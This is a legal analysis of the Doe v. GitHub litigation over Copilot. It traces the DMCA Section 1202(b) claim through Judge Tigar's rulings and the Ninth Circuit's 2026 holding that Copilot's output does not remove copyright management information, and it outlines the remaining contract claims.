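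The programmers argued that larger models memorize more, and added that GitHub was adopting GPT-4, a larger model than Codex. Tigar did not discuss GPT-4. He objected that the study by Carlini and colleagues was not exclusively about Codex or Copilot and did not concern the programmers' works. He also relied on the study's remark, taken from GitHub, that Copilot rarely emits memorized code in ordinary use.

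Tigar's best point came from the rest of the same sentence in the study, according to which most memorization appears when the prompt is a long excerpt very similar to the training data. The programmers' lawyers had used prompts of this kind. If Copilot still failed to return an identical copy, as Tigar believed, their test was evidence against them. He concluded that the study showed, at most, that a user could "theoretically" prompt Copilot to match someone else's code.

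The judge made the dismissal final because he had already dismissed the claim once on the same ground. Judges have discretion to refuse another attempt when plaintiffs have repeatedly failed to fix a defect. In the same order, he allowed the contract claim over the open-source licenses to proceed.

### Doe 5's second test

Tigar's finding that no output was identical conflicts with the programmers' lawyers' allegation that Copilot completed the second of Doe 5's tests with "a verbatim copy" of the original. They listed no differences for that test, and presumably would have if there were any, since they reported "small cosmetic variations in line breaks" for the third.

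Tigar quoted this allegation in the background section of the January 2024 order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, but did not return to it in his analysis. The phrases about modification that he quoted in the analysis come from the descriptions of Doe 1's code, Doe 2's code and Doe 5's first example. In June 2024 he cited the paragraph that introduces Doe 5's second example, where the lawyers refer to "multiple modified copies," but not the paragraph two later, which contains the verbatim completion. He then agreed with OpenAI that the complaint lacked "even a single example" of an identical copy.

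This is the least satisfactory part of the two rulings, since a judge must accept specific factual allegations as true on a motion to dismiss. Tigar might have had good reasons to discount this one:

- He had the unredacted complaint, with the original and the output printed in it, and may have seen a difference that the lawyers had overlooked. A judge need not accept a description that the plaintiff's own exhibits contradict. GitHub and Microsoft, who had also seen the code, insisted that the output was similar but not identical.
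- He may have meant "identical" in the second sense. Doe 5's file contained at least three tests, so even a perfect copy of one is only part of the work.
- He may have regarded the test as boilerplate that Copilot could have worked out from the first test in the prompt.

But Tigar gave none of these reasons for Doe 5's test, and outsiders can't check the first because the code is blacked out. The second would have been enough to dismiss the claim, but only if he held that an exact copy of part of a file never counts as identical. If "identical" only means word for word, Doe 5 had alleged what Tigar said was missing, and at least Doe 5's claim should have survived.

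The programmers' lawyers made the allegation easy to miss. They put it under the heading "Essentially Verbatim," introduced it as one of several modified copies, and, according to Tigar, spent much of their opposition arguing that copies did not have to be identical.

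## How did the DMCA claim reach the Ninth Circuit, and what did each side argue?

Tigar's June 2024 order ended the DMCA claim in his court. The programmers would ordinarily have had to wait until the whole case was over to appeal, but they got permission to appeal early on the question of whether Section 1202(b) requires an identical copy. The companies then stopped defending the strict form of that requirement, and the two sides argued mostly about what it means to "remove" CMI.

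### Permission to appeal early

Under 28 U.S.C. § 1291, federal appeals courts normally review only "final decisions" of trial courts. This final-judgment rule keeps a case from being appealed several times. Tigar's June order was not final because the two contract claims were still pending. Without an exception, the programmers would have had to take those claims through discovery, class certification and perhaps a trial before they could appeal. If they had then won the appeal, they would have had to repeat much of that process for the DMCA claim.

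Section 1292(b) contains an exception. A trial judge can certify an order for an interlocutory appeal by finding in writing that it meets three conditions. Tigar did so on September 27, 2024, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Certify Order for Interlocutory Appeal* (2024):

1. **The order involves a controlling question of law.** A question is controlling if the answer could materially affect the outcome of the case. Tigar called this one a "purely legal question of statutory interpretation." A win would also revive what the programmers' lawyers described as the "heart of their class case."
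2. **There is substantial ground for difference of opinion.** It isn't enough that the losing party strongly disagrees with the judge. Tigar knew of no appeals court that had ruled on the question, and trial judges had reached different conclusions.
3. **An immediate appeal may materially advance the end of the litigation.** Tigar thought an early answer would save both sides time and money, and would help in other cases in the circuit that raised the same issue.

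The first finding proved optimistic, since much of the appeal was about how Copilot works and what exactly the programmers had alleged.

The programmers were also thinking of money. According to GitHub and Microsoft's *Response to Petition for Permission to Appeal Order* (2024), the programmers told Tigar that the DMCA claim represented "the bulk of" their damages. They then told the Ninth Circuit that damages could reach billions of dollars. OpenAI (2025) correctly objected in its appeal brief that the DMCA count no longer asked for damages. The programmers may have hoped to restore that request after a win.

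Tigar also granted the plaintiffs' request to pause the rest of the case. The defendants did not claim that a pause would hurt them, and discovery, in which the parties exchange evidence, had barely begun. Without a pause, the parties might have had to repeat discovery, expert testimony and class certification if the Ninth Circuit revived the DMCA claim. But for almost two years, the pause held up the two contract claims that Tigar had allowed to proceed.

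The Ninth Circuit could still refuse the appeal. The programmers petitioned the court on October 7, 2024, the last of the ten days the statute allows. GitHub and Microsoft opposed the petition, calling it "an advisory opinion waiting to happen." They argued that the programmers lacked standing, had not identified the copyrighted works at issue, and would lose on other grounds however the court ruled on identical copies.

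In the Ninth Circuit's *Order* (2024), dated December 19, Judges Sidney Thomas and Richard Tallman granted the petition in one sentence, without giving reasons. The petition and the companies' opposition to it are on docket 24-6136, while the later briefs are on the appeal's docket, 24-7700.

### The disagreement among trial judges

Tigar showed that the question was open by citing *Kirk Kara* and *Andersen v. Stability AI*, an August 2024 decision of his own court, in favor of the identicality requirement and the first three decisions in this table against it. The programmers relied on the fourth decision in their petition.

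| Decision | What the judge did | GitHub and Microsoft's answer in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| *ADR International v. Institute for Supply Management* (Texas, 2023) | Found no "identical copy" requirement in the plain wording of the statute | A real conflict, but the defendant had copied an entire work and changed it only superficially |
| *Oracle v. Rimini Street* (Nevada, 2023) | Rejected the requirement because it would weaken the statute's protections | Rimini had raised the argument improperly, and the copying was deliberate and direct |
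| *Beijing Meishe v. TikTok* (Northern California, July 2024) | Declined to dismiss a claim about source code on this ground | The judge left the question open because the facts differed from those of earlier cases |
| *Real World Media v. Daily Caller* (Washington, D.C., August 2024) | Wrote that "nothing in § 1202(b) requires precise equivalence" | The judge called the question "a red herring here" |

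GitHub and Microsoft concluded that only the Texas decision really conflicted with Tigar's. They had a point about the TikTok case, but they were too quick to dismiss *Oracle*, where the Nevada judge gave a reason for rejecting the requirement that copies be identical. They also did not discuss *New Parent World v. True to Life Productions*, in which a federal judge in Arizona held, three days before Tigar certified his order, that the language of the DMCA "does not require identical copies." Nevada and Arizona are both in the Ninth Circuit, so trial judges there disagreed with each other.

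The companies' better point was that none of these judges had approved a claim over anything like Copilot's short, modified snippets. Most of the decisions involved a defendant who had obtained the plaintiff's work and changed it. The programmers could therefore lose the claim even if the Ninth Circuit rejected the identicality requirement.

### "Identical" and "copies"

Section 1202(b)(1) forbids removing CMI and does not mention what happens to the rest of the work. In their *Appellants' Opening Brief*, the programmers' lawyers argued that the violation is complete as soon as someone removes the CMI with the required state of mind. On this reading, it doesn't matter whether the person also renames a variable.

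Paragraph (3) needs more argument, because it covers distributing "copies of works," which might mean only exact copies. The lawyers answered that copyright law had never used the word so narrowly. They quoted Judge Learned Hand, who wrote in 1930 that copyright could not be limited to the literal text, "else a plagiarist would escape by immaterial variations." They also argued that the general definition of "copies" as material objects "from which the work can be perceived" would contain superfluous words if every copy were exact. That argument is weak, because the quoted words distinguish objects that hold a work, such as a printed page or a disk, from objects that don't, and that distinction would be just as useful if every copy were exact.

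They made a stronger argument from the neighboring provisions. Section 1201 of the DMCA contains the phrase "identical copy," and other parts of copyright law refer to "exact copies" and "complete copies." Congress evidently knew how to require an exact copy and did not do so in Section 1202. GitHub and Microsoft had replied in 2024 that the phrase in Section 1201 belongs to an obscure exemption for libraries, and that Congress had left words such as "adaptation" and "derivative" out of Section 1202. The second point is a fair argument against applying Section 1202 to loose imitations, but the section still doesn't contain the word "identical."

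The lawyers also argued that a copy of only part of a work can count as a copy. When a computer starts a program, it often loads only part of the code into its working memory. Before the DMCA, courts had held that loading software this way makes a copy, so a repair company could infringe copyright just by switching on a customer's machine. In the DMCA, Congress protected repair companies from such claims. The lawyers argued that Congress would not have needed to protect partial loading if a partial copy were not a copy.

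On appeal, GitHub and Microsoft used the definition of "copies" to support their own reading of Section 1202. CMI is information "conveyed in connection with copies" of a work, and copies are material objects, so the companies read the section as protecting the information attached to a particular object, such as a printed book or a digital file. Hand was explaining what counts as infringement, which was a different question. This distinction answers the programmers' argument from older copyright law well, but it doesn't support requiring the final product to be identical, since someone can remove the notice from a file and then change the file.

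### A rule that nobody defended

The programmers' lawyers gave examples of what a strict rule would allow:

- Someone could strip the CMI from George Orwell's *1984* and escape liability by ending the first sentence with an exclamation mark.
- A film studio could do the same with *Star Wars* by changing the typeface of the opening text.
- A technology company could take several million lines of a competitor's code, delete every notice, and hire an amateur to rewrite one or two lines.

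They argued that this would be especially strange in a statute aimed at people who have reason to know they are helping or hiding infringement, because such people are the most likely to make a small change if it would protect them.

The companies did not defend these results. GitHub and Microsoft called the strict rule a "caricature" and asked the court to treat the lack of an identical copy as "a weighty factor that will often drive the result." OpenAI called identicality a "general rule of thumb." Both reasoned that only deleting a notice usually leaves an otherwise identical work, while making something new usually produces differences. They argued that *Kirk Kara* and the other decisions Tigar cited had always used identicality this way. In *Kirk Kara*, for example, the competitor's ring differed from the original, which suggested that nobody had made an exact copy and then removed the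 engraving.

This was a retreat from the defendants' earlier statement to Tigar that "only removal of CMI from a complete copy suffices," which the programmers' lawyers quoted in their *Appellants' Reply Brief* (2025). Since the defendants now agreed that superficial changes do not prevent liability, the lawyers asked the Ninth Circuit to accept the concession, reverse the dismissal and let Tigar consider the rest. They also argued that the defendants could not raise the "weighty factor" theory for the first time on appeal.

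The companies answered that they had argued from the start that Section 1202(b) requires removal. Tigar's May 2023 order supports them, because in it he rejected their distinction between removing a notice and leaving it out. They also pointed out that under Section 1292(b) a judge certifies an order, not a question, so the appeals court can consider other arguments about that order. The programmers were right that the companies had changed their position on identicality, but that did not oblige the Ninth Circuit to revive the claim if the claim failed for another reason.

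### What it means to remove something

The companies mainly argued that a person can remove something only from a place that already contains it. OpenAI gave the example of a woman who can remove a grandchild named in her will but has not removed a niece she never included. By the same reasoning, someone who downloads a photograph and deletes the photographer's name from the file has removed CMI, but someone who takes a new picture of the photograph has not, even if the new picture infringes copyright.

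OpenAI added that Congress could have written "omit" or "leave out" in Section 1202(b), but it wrote only "remove or alter." By contrast, in Section 1201, which deals with technical locks on copyrighted works, Congress listed "avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating, or otherwise impairing" a lock.

The companies also relied on *Falkner v. General Motors*, a 2018 California decision. An artist had painted a mural across two walls of a parking garage and signed one of them. A photographer took a picture of a Cadillac beside the other wall, and General Motors used the picture on Instagram. The judge held that choosing an angle that left out the signature did not remove it. GitHub and Microsoft contrasted this with *Murphy v. Millennium Radio Group*, a 2011 appeals court decision about a photograph that someone had cropped to cut off the printed credit.

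The programmers' lawyers accepted that the CMI must come from an existing work. They argued that the mural case was different because the photographer never had a copy with the signature on it, while the defendants had downloaded the programmers' files with their notices. They also argued that although an otherwise identical copy without its notice suggests removal, a changed copy does not rule it out. If a thief tears the copyright page and the last chapter out of a stolen book and sells the rest, the book is no longer identical to the original, but the thief has plainly removed CMI.

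They were right about the logic, and the companies could agree with them about the stolen book. The harder problem was to show that something similar had happened with Copilot. The lawyers offered several signs:

- **Early output.** Copilot had sometimes produced notices and license texts at first, and later mostly stopped.
- **The filter.** The lawyers took GitHub's ability to link a match to its license as an admission that Copilot was reproducing somebody's code and not writing its own.
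- **Doe 1's comments.** The lawyers wrote that Copilot's output for Doe 1 included the actual comments in his code. They said this proved that the defendants had copied whole files, comments included, and removed the CMI.

A copied comment can be good evidence that a model learned from a particular file, and Xu and colleagues required one in their test for striking similarity. It is less conclusive here because the lawyers had typed 22 lines of the same file into the prompt. Even if it shows copying, it doesn't show that the copyright notice was removed, since a model that continues a file from the middle would normally leave out the notice anyway. The filter doesn't show removal either.

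The programmers' best precedent was *Friedman v. Live Nation Merchandise*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. A merchandise company had used exact copies of a photographer's pictures without his CMI, and the court found a "compelling inference" that someone had removed it. The judges added that even a "striking similarity" may permit an inference of copying. The programmers' lawyers argued that this was enough for a complaint, since only the defendants knew how they had processed the code. OpenAI stressed that the photographs in *Friedman* were exact copies. The programmers had the better reading of the court's words, but a photograph doesn't reappear on a T-shirt unless someone has copied it. With Copilot, the notice might instead be missing because the model had predicted the code without it.

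The lawyers also left open when the CMI was removed. They suggested that the defendants might have stripped it before training, or that the models might remove it as they produce output. The second possibility fits poorly with their complaint's allegation that Codex and Copilot "have no way to determine" whether nearby text is a license. A model that can't recognize a license can hardly remove one deliberately, although a separate program could.

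### Fan fiction and a right to credit

The companies warned that the programmers' reading would reach far beyond piracy. GitHub and Microsoft gave the example of fan fiction that borrows elements from a *Twilight* novel. The story might infringe copyright, they argued, but its author has not removed Stephenie Meyer's name, because it was never on the story. They added that under the programmers' theory, even someone who paraphrased a page of their brief without the information on its cover would have "removed" CMI.

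The companies argued that this would create a general right to credit, which American copyright law does not contain. Congress has given the creators of certain works of visual art a narrow right to be credited for them. The companies argued that it would be strange if Congress had given everyone a much broader right through two verbs in the DMCA.

OpenAI focused on statutory damages. For ordinary infringement, these require registration and reach at most $30,000 per work, while a plaintiff can get up to $25,000 for each violation of Section 1202 without registration. OpenAI feared that nearly every infringement suit would gain a DMCA claim, and that people with no valid infringement claim would sue under the DMCA instead. The comparison is somewhat one-sided, because the maximum for willful infringement is $150,000 per work, and a Section 1202(b) claim also requires proof of what the defendant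 knew. But OpenAI's concern about plaintiffs who avoid an infringement claim did apply to this case.

The programmers' lawyers replied that they were not asking for a right to credit, and that a writer of vampire romances had nothing to fear from their claim. But they said that someone who received Meyer's manuscript, deleted the title page and then turned the text into a new story would have removed CMI. The two sides barely disagreed about these examples, but they did disagree about which of the two writers Copilot resembles.

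The lawyers' denial is in tension with the remedy they wanted, an injunction to make Copilot include CMI with its output. They would presumably answer that Copilot's output is a copy of existing code, so the CMI should have been there all along. That answer is consistent for outputs that are near-copies. But to obey the injunction, a company would have to decide whether each suggestion was new code or somebody else's, and nobody in the appeal proposed a test for that.

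### Infringement and training

GitHub and Microsoft also asked the Ninth Circuit to affirm on a ground that Tigar had not used in June 2024. Under *Stevens v. CoreLogic*, a plaintiff has to show that the missing CMI is likely to lead to future infringement. The companies argued that the programmers had never identified an infringing use of their code. They said that even if a Copilot user copied a few lines, that might well be lawful, because copyright protects functional code only thinly and fair use is often a strong defense for software.

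GitHub and Microsoft also objected to Tigar's earlier reliance on GitHub's takedown notices, because the complaint does not describe a single takedown involving missing CMI. This is a good objection, since most takedown notices are about ordinary infringement. The programmers' lawyers replied that the companies were in effect demanding proof of actual infringement, although Congress wrote Section 1202 to stop piracy before it happens. *Stevens* does not require that proof. A plaintiff can also rely on a pattern of past conduct, but the programmers had not described one.

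The programmers argued that they should win even if the statute required identical copies. Under their input theory, the defendants had taken exact copies of the code, stripped the CMI and trained the models on what was left. This theory avoids the problem with Copilot's modified output, because deleting a header from an exact copy is removal under any reading of the statute.

The companies objected that the programmers had never made this argument to Tigar. OpenAI quoted the programmers' lawyer, who had told Tigar that the models "ingested all of the code" including the licenses. If so, nobody had stripped the licenses before training. The programmers' lawyers answered that their complaint accused the defendants of stripping CMI after the programmers uploaded their code and before Copilot distributed it. They had also mentioned removal "before distribution" in an earlier brief, and GitHub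 had acknowledged this at the time. They said the timing became important only when the defendants changed their position on identicality.

Removing the notices before training would explain why later versions of Copilot produced fewer of them, but so would the change GitHub described. The complaint contains no direct evidence of removal. The panel later treated the input theory as forfeited.

### The outside briefs and the hearing

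Several organizations filed friend-of-the-court briefs, which let people outside a lawsuit advise the judges. Publishers and the Authors Guild, a writers' organization, supported the programmers. Two digital rights groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Public Knowledge, supported the defendants, as did law professors, technology trade groups and Authors Alliance, another writers' organization. ACT, a trade association for app developers, supported neither side.

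According to the programmers' reply, the defendants' supporters warned that a broad reading would make merely creating a derivative or similar work a DMCA violation. The programmers' lawyers called such policy concerns irrelevant because they were objecting only to the removal of existing CMI. They also noted that the supporters, like the defendants, accepted that superficial changes do not defeat a claim.

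Three judges heard oral argument on February 11, 2026. The programmers wanted them to reject the strict identicality requirement and send the case back to Tigar, while the companies wanted the judges to decide for themselves whether the complaint described any removal.

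## What did the Ninth Circuit decide in September 2026?

The Ninth Circuit held that the programmers had not described a violation of Section 1202(b), because Copilot does not remove CMI from anything when it produces code. Judge Miller wrote that Copilot's output is a new work that never contained CMI. Tigar had dismissed the claim for lack of identical copies, but Miller did not base the decision on that. The panel also declined to consider the input theory, that the defendants stripped CMI from the code before or during training, because the programmers had forfeited it.

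Judges Sidney Thomas and Stanley Blumenfeld joined the opinion. Thomas was one of the two judges who agreed in 2024 to hear the appeal. Blumenfeld, a trial judge from the Central District of California, was filling a seat on the appeals court.

The ruling did not end the lawsuit, because the appeal covered only the DMCA claim. Miller also lists two claims for breach of contract. The court staff's summary correctly describes the dismissal of "part of an action," but Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* reported that the court had affirmed "the dismissal of a case." Law360 also gave the forfeited input theory as the reason for the ruling and left out the main holding, which is about output.

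### What "remove or alter" means

Suppose that Ada Sample, the invented programmer, has published another file under the MIT License. It contains a header and one function of ten lines:

```
// Copyright (c) 2019 Ada Sample
// (... MIT permission notice and warranty disclaimer ...)

function longestWord(text) {
  const words = text.trim().split(/\s+/);
  let longest = "";
  for (const word of words) {
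    if (word.length > longest.length) {
      longest = word;
    }
  }
  return longest;
}
```

Section 1202(b)(1) makes it unlawful to "intentionally remove or alter" CMI, but does not specify what the CMI must be removed from. Miller reads it to mean removal from "a copy of an existing protected work." That phrase is not in paragraph (1), but it fits the statute's definition of CMI as information conveyed in connection with copies of a work. GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI had argued for this reading.

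Miller took his account of how Copilot works from the programmers' complaint, which described a model that finds statistical patterns in code and produces the "most statistically likely completion, based on the examples it reviewed in training." If a user types the first line of `longestWord`, the model predicts the rest without opening Ada's file, so the software has no copy of the file from which to delete her header. Miller therefore concluded that Copilot and Codex "create new works that never contained that information."

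CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026) quotes the rule he drew from this reading. Plaintiffs must allege that the defendants "removed or altered CMI from copies of existing protected works." It is not enough to allege that a "similar or derivative work" lacks the CMI, "without facts showing its removal or alteration."

The rule and the conclusion about Copilot differ slightly. Under the rule, the programmers needed more facts, but Miller also writes that their allegations "show" that Copilot does not remove CMI, which means their own description of the product defeated the claim. A later plaintiff probably can't succeed just by describing a language model predicting code, but could still succeed with evidence of something beyond a model's ordinary operation, such as a company document about a program that deletes copyright notices.

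The Ninth Circuit affirmed Tigar's dismissal based on a distinction between removing CMI and leaving it out, which he had rejected in May 2023. Appeals courts review the result and can affirm it on any ground that the record supports.

### Distributing code without its CMI

The programmers had also sued under Section 1202(b)(3), which applies only to distributors who know that someone has removed or altered the CMI. If nobody removed any CMI, there is no removal for the distributor to know about, so the claim under paragraph (3) fails along with the one under paragraph (1), whether or not Copilot's output counts as a "copy" of Ada's function.

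Miller's rule is worded a little too broadly for paragraph (3). It requires plaintiffs to allege that "defendants" removed or altered the CMI, but the statute also covers a website that knowingly distributes a file after someone else has deleted its header. The wording fits this case because the programmers accused no one else of removing their CMI, but a later court should probably not read it as protecting such a website.

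### What became of the identicality requirement

According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, the question on appeal was whether paragraphs (1) and (3) "impose an 'identicality' requirement." The panel's decision does not depend on the answer. Miller agreed with Tigar that the programmers had failed to state a claim, but his test is whether someone removed or altered CMI, and it does not include the word "identical."

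A strict identicality requirement is hard to reconcile with this test, because someone who deletes a notice and then changes one word has still removed CMI from a copy of an existing work. John Lee, who heads intellectual property policy at the Computer & Communications Industry Association, writes that the decision does not automatically protect works that are only substantially similar, but that similarity can still be circumstantial evidence of removal. This gives identicality roughly the role the companies proposed on appeal, as a fact that helps a court infer what happened.

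The programmers lost the claim, but the Ninth Circuit did not uphold Tigar's rule as he had stated it. Trial judges in the circuit should no longer dismiss a claim just because the defendant's version differs from the original. They will first have to ask whether the plaintiff has plausibly described a removal.

For model-generated code, however, the panel's rule is harder on plaintiffs than Tigar's. Tigar would have let the claim proceed if the programmers had shown an identical copy. Miller acknowledged that the programmers alleged Copilot sometimes produces "identical copies of code Copilot was trained on" and gave examples they called "essentially verbatim," but he found no violation. An exact match is good evidence that a model was trained on Ada's file, but it doesn't show that anyone deleted her header.

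The panel's rule also makes the dispute over Doe 5's second test less important, because the programmers would have needed facts about removal even if the copy was perfect.

It is not entirely clear how the decision applies to exact copies, because the sentence that CCIA quotes rejects claims based on a "similar or derivative work" without CMI and does not mention identical works. A plaintiff with an undisputed word-for-word output could argue that the sentence does not apply. But that plaintiff would still have to overcome the holding about Copilot, which depends on how the model produces code rather than how closely the output matches the original.

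### The input theory

The programmers also argued that the defendants had removed CMI and used exact copies of the works for training, according to Mealey's *Coders Push Back On DMCA Identicality Ruling In AI Case* (2025).

In Ada's case, this would mean that OpenAI downloaded her file with its header, ran a program that deleted the header, and trained a model on the remaining ten lines. These facts are close to what the panel's rule requires, since the downloaded file is a copy of an existing work and the program removed CMI from it. Any violation would have happened during training, so what Copilot later showed its users would not matter.

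The panel treated this argument as forfeited. According to Law360, the panel ruled that the programmers had not given enough notice that they wanted to pursue a theory about inputs. Appeals courts generally refuse to consider an argument that a party did not properly make in the trial court, because the trial judge would otherwise have no chance to rule on it and the other side would have no chance to answer it with evidence. A party can forfeit an argument without deliberately giving it up.

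The programmers had some basis for saying they had raised the theory. But the allegations they cited in their *Appellants' Reply Brief* covered everything between the upload of their code and its distribution by Copilot. That period includes when Copilot generates its output, so the allegations did not clearly refer to training. The lawyers had also rewritten other claims around training in June 2023, which suggests they could have done the same for the DMCA claim. The panel's decision on this point seems fair, although it meant the programmers lost without a ruling on what may have been their better argument.

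At the hearing, their lawyer Jesse Panuccio described another way of removing CMI. He told the judges that after copying the code, the defendants "trained these programs to ignore or remove the CMI," Courthouse News reported. Training a model to ignore notices is different from deleting them from its training files, because the model could learn from Ada's whole file, including the header, and then learn to leave such headers out of its answers. This is hard to fit into the panel's rule, because Ada's header would stay in the training file and never appear in the model's answer.

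Because of the forfeiture, the Ninth Circuit did not decide whether stripping CMI from training files violates Section 1202(b). A plaintiff who raised the theory properly would still have to prove that the company had reason to know the removal would help or hide infringement. That could be difficult if the company deleted headers only to keep a model from wasting capacity on thousands of copies of the same license. The company might also argue that nobody outside the company sees the training files, or that training is fair use, so there was no infringement to hide.

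There is also little public evidence that OpenAI deleted the notices. None of the filters that Chen and colleagues listed for Codex removed headers from files, and an early version of Copilot could hardly have reproduced the GPL if its training data had contained no licenses. The companies have published less about the training data for later models.

Forfeiting the input theory may also have hurt the programmers' output theory. Suppose they had shown that a program stripped Ada's header before training and that Copilot later emitted her function exactly. They could have argued under paragraph (3) that GitHub was distributing a copy of her work knowing that someone had removed its CMI. GitHub might have answered that the CMI must have been removed from the distributed copy itself, or from a copy directly traceable to it. The panel had no reason to settle this, since the removal was not properly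 before it.

### Four acts and three rules

The table applies three readings of Section 1202(b) to four things that could happen to Ada's `longestWord` file. It assumes that the function is creative enough for copyright protection, that nobody had permission to leave out the notice, and that each defendant had the required knowledge about infringement. A judge might well find such an ordinary function too simple to protect, though.

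| Act | The programmers' reading | The identicality requirement | The panel's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer copies the file, deletes the header and posts the rest | Violation | Violation | Violation |
| A model emits the ten lines verbatim | Violation | Violation, if leaving out the header counts as removing it | No violation without facts showing removal |
| A model emits a variant, with `longest` renamed `best` | Violation, if the variant is still a copy | No violation | No violation without facts showing removal |
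| A training pipeline strips the header from a downloaded copy | Violation | Probably a violation, but Tigar did not rule on it | Undecided; the panel treated the argument as forfeited |

The developer in the first row violates the section under all the readings. If the developer also renamed a variable, the act would still violate the section under the panel's rule, but not under the strict identicality requirement.

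In the second row, the result under the identicality requirement depends on Tigar's earlier view that leaving out a notice can amount to removing it. Both senses of "identical" give the same result here because the function is the only code in Ada's file.

Under the panel's rule, the second and third rows have the same result. Renaming a variable matters only as evidence, because it makes the output look a little less like something copied from Ada's file. The programmers would reach the opposite result for both rows, but they did not claim that every function that finds the longest word in a text would violate the section.

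Small changes to the facts can move an act from one row to another. Suppose a model emits both the header and the function, and a separate program deletes the header before the user sees it. The case could then depend on whether the model's raw output is "a copy of an existing protected work." The panel did not have such facts before it.

Copilot can now also work as a coding agent that opens and changes a user's files, which raises a simpler problem. If Ada's file is in a project and the user tells the agent to delete all the comments, the agent deletes her notice from an actual copy. This is much like the case in the first row, except that software carries out the deletion. A court would still have to decide whose intention counts, but it could not say that the edited file never contained CMI.

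### Is a verbatim output a new work?

The weakest part of the holding is the phrase "new works." Under the Copyright Act, a work is created when someone first fixes it in a copy. Ada created `longestWord` when she first saved it. If a model that has memorized the function outputs the same ten lines and the user saves them, copyright law would normally treat the result as another copy of her work. The Act defines copies as objects in which a work is fixed "by any method now known or later ..." which includes predicting tokens. A new work would also need some originality, which an exact reproduction lacks.

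This objection does not apply to every match. Two programmers can independently write the same short function, and perhaps a model that has learned how such functions usually look can too. That would not be copying in the legal sense. But the plaintiffs alleged that Copilot reproduced code from its training data, and a judge has to assume that allegation is true on a motion to dismiss.

The best reply is that the holding doesn't depend on the word "works." Even if Copilot's output is a new copy of Ada's function, that copy never contained her header. Suppose someone writes out a poem from memory on a card, without the poet's name. The card is a copy, and selling it may infringe the copyright, but nobody has removed the poet's name from anything. Section 1202(b)(1) forbids removing or altering CMI, but it does not require people to add CMI to the copies they make.

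That reply is convincing for the poem, but "never contained" can't be the whole test. A programmer can use a single command to copy everything in Ada's file except the header into a new file. This leaves her original intact, and the new file never had a header. Taken literally, the panel's reasoning would excuse this, even though only the order of the steps differs from the first row of the table. A court would surely treat the two alike. It could distinguish Copilot by saying that the programmer worked from a particular copy that carried the notice, while the model did not.

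If that is the real distinction, a violation depends on how the output came about, which usually only the company knows. The programmers' best objection to losing on a motion to dismiss is that they had not yet had a chance to examine how the defendants prepared the code, trained the models and processed their output. But a plaintiff has to allege facts that make a violation plausible before getting access to a defendant's records. The programmers' complaint described the prediction of likely code in some detail, but the removal of notices only in general terms.

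The panel's reading of "remove" seems right, even though "new works" is a poor description of memorized code, because Section 1202(b) was not Ada's only protection. A verbatim output can infringe her copyright, and an infringement claim requires no proof of removal, but the programmers chose not to bring one. The reading may still seem odd because the same ten lines can be lawful under the section when a model emits them and unlawful when a person cuts them out of a file, although Ada loses credit either way.

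### Reactions to the ruling

Most of the early comments came from organizations on the winning side. On the day the ruling appeared, Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) called it a big win for "internet users and programmers". EFF campaigns against broad readings of copyright law, and EFF and Public Knowledge (2025) had filed a brief supporting the defendants. The ruling went against programmers who publish code and want credit for it, so Mullin was presumably thinking of those who reuse and adapt code.

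In 2025 EFF had warned that a win for the programmers would create "a freestanding right of attribution," with consequences well beyond AI. The panel's rule avoids that result, because an author who shows only that a similar work lacks a credit has no claim. EFF had also explained the identicality rule as separating CMI that someone removed from an existing work from CMI that is missing from a new one. The panel made this distinction the test itself.

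CCIA represents technology companies and also had an interest in the outcome. It had joined another industry group in filing Chamber of Progress and CCIA's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025), which also supported the defendants. The title of Lee's article, "The Ninth Circuit saves AI Training in DMCA Case," overstates the ruling. The panel did not decide whether removing CMI for training is lawful, and since the programmers had not sued for infringement, it did not have to decide whether training is fair use. Lee is more careful in the article itself, where he writes that the decision is "not a blanket defense" and that AI-generated code can still lead to copyright or DMCA liability.

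Within a day, Anthropic cited the opinion in its defense against a group of music publishers, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026).

The decision was a defeat for rightsholders on output but not on training. The Authors Guild, the Association of American Publishers, the News/Media Alliance and an international association of scientific publishers had filed a joint brief supporting the programmers. The Authors Guild is itself suing OpenAI. In the Ninth Circuit, these groups' members can no longer base a CMI claim solely on the absence of a byline or copyright notice from a chatbot's answer. They can still sue for infringement, and can still argue that a company stripped CMI from its training files.

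The law firm Fenwick, which works mainly for technology and life sciences companies, titled its commentary "Nothing to Remove: Ninth Circuit Holds Copilot Creates New Code, Not Stripped Copies." The title fairly summarizes the holding, but it could suggest that the judges examined Copilot and found that it does not copy. They had only the programmers' complaint before them, and they accepted for the purposes of the appeal that Copilot sometimes reproduces existing code.

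## Which claims remain, and what must the programmers prove?

Two claims for breach of contract remain, both under California law. In the first, the programmers accuse all the defendants of breaking the open-source licenses. In the second, they accuse GitHub of selling their code after agreeing not to.

| | License claim | Selling claim |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the complaint | Count 2 | Count 3 |
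| Defendants | GitHub, Microsoft and the OpenAI entities | GitHub alone |
| Contract | The open-source license on each programmer's code | GitHub's terms of service, privacy statement and Copilot terms |
| Alleged breach | Copilot outputs code without the author's name, copyright notice and license | GitHub charges for a product that outputs the code |
| Rulings on its validity | Tigar let it proceed in May 2023 and June 2024 | None on the present version |

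The table follows the second amended complaint by the Joseph Saveri Law Firm. The complaint brings the selling claim against "GitHub," which it defines as GitHub, Inc., so Microsoft faces only the license claim. However, Judge Tigar's June 2024 order in the US District Court for the Northern District of California described the selling claim as against "Defendant GitHub," his shorthand for GitHub and Microsoft together.

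The selling claim remains in the case partly because no defendant has challenged it. The defendants did not challenge either contract claim in 2023. In the next round, OpenAI challenged the license claim, while GitHub and Microsoft challenged only some of the remedies.

To win a contract case in California, a plaintiff has to prove that there was a contract, that the plaintiff kept their side of it (or had an excuse), that the defendant broke it, and that the breach caused a loss. The programmers will probably have the most trouble with the first and the last.

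### Is an open-source license a contract?

A license can also be a bare permission, in which case a company that ignores its terms may infringe the author's copyright but breaks no promise. Eben Moglen, for many years the Free Software Foundation's lawyer, took this view of the GPL. He argued that people must follow it, whether or not they promised to, because copyright law gives them no other right to copy the program. The programmers need their licenses to count as contracts because they didn't sue for infringement.

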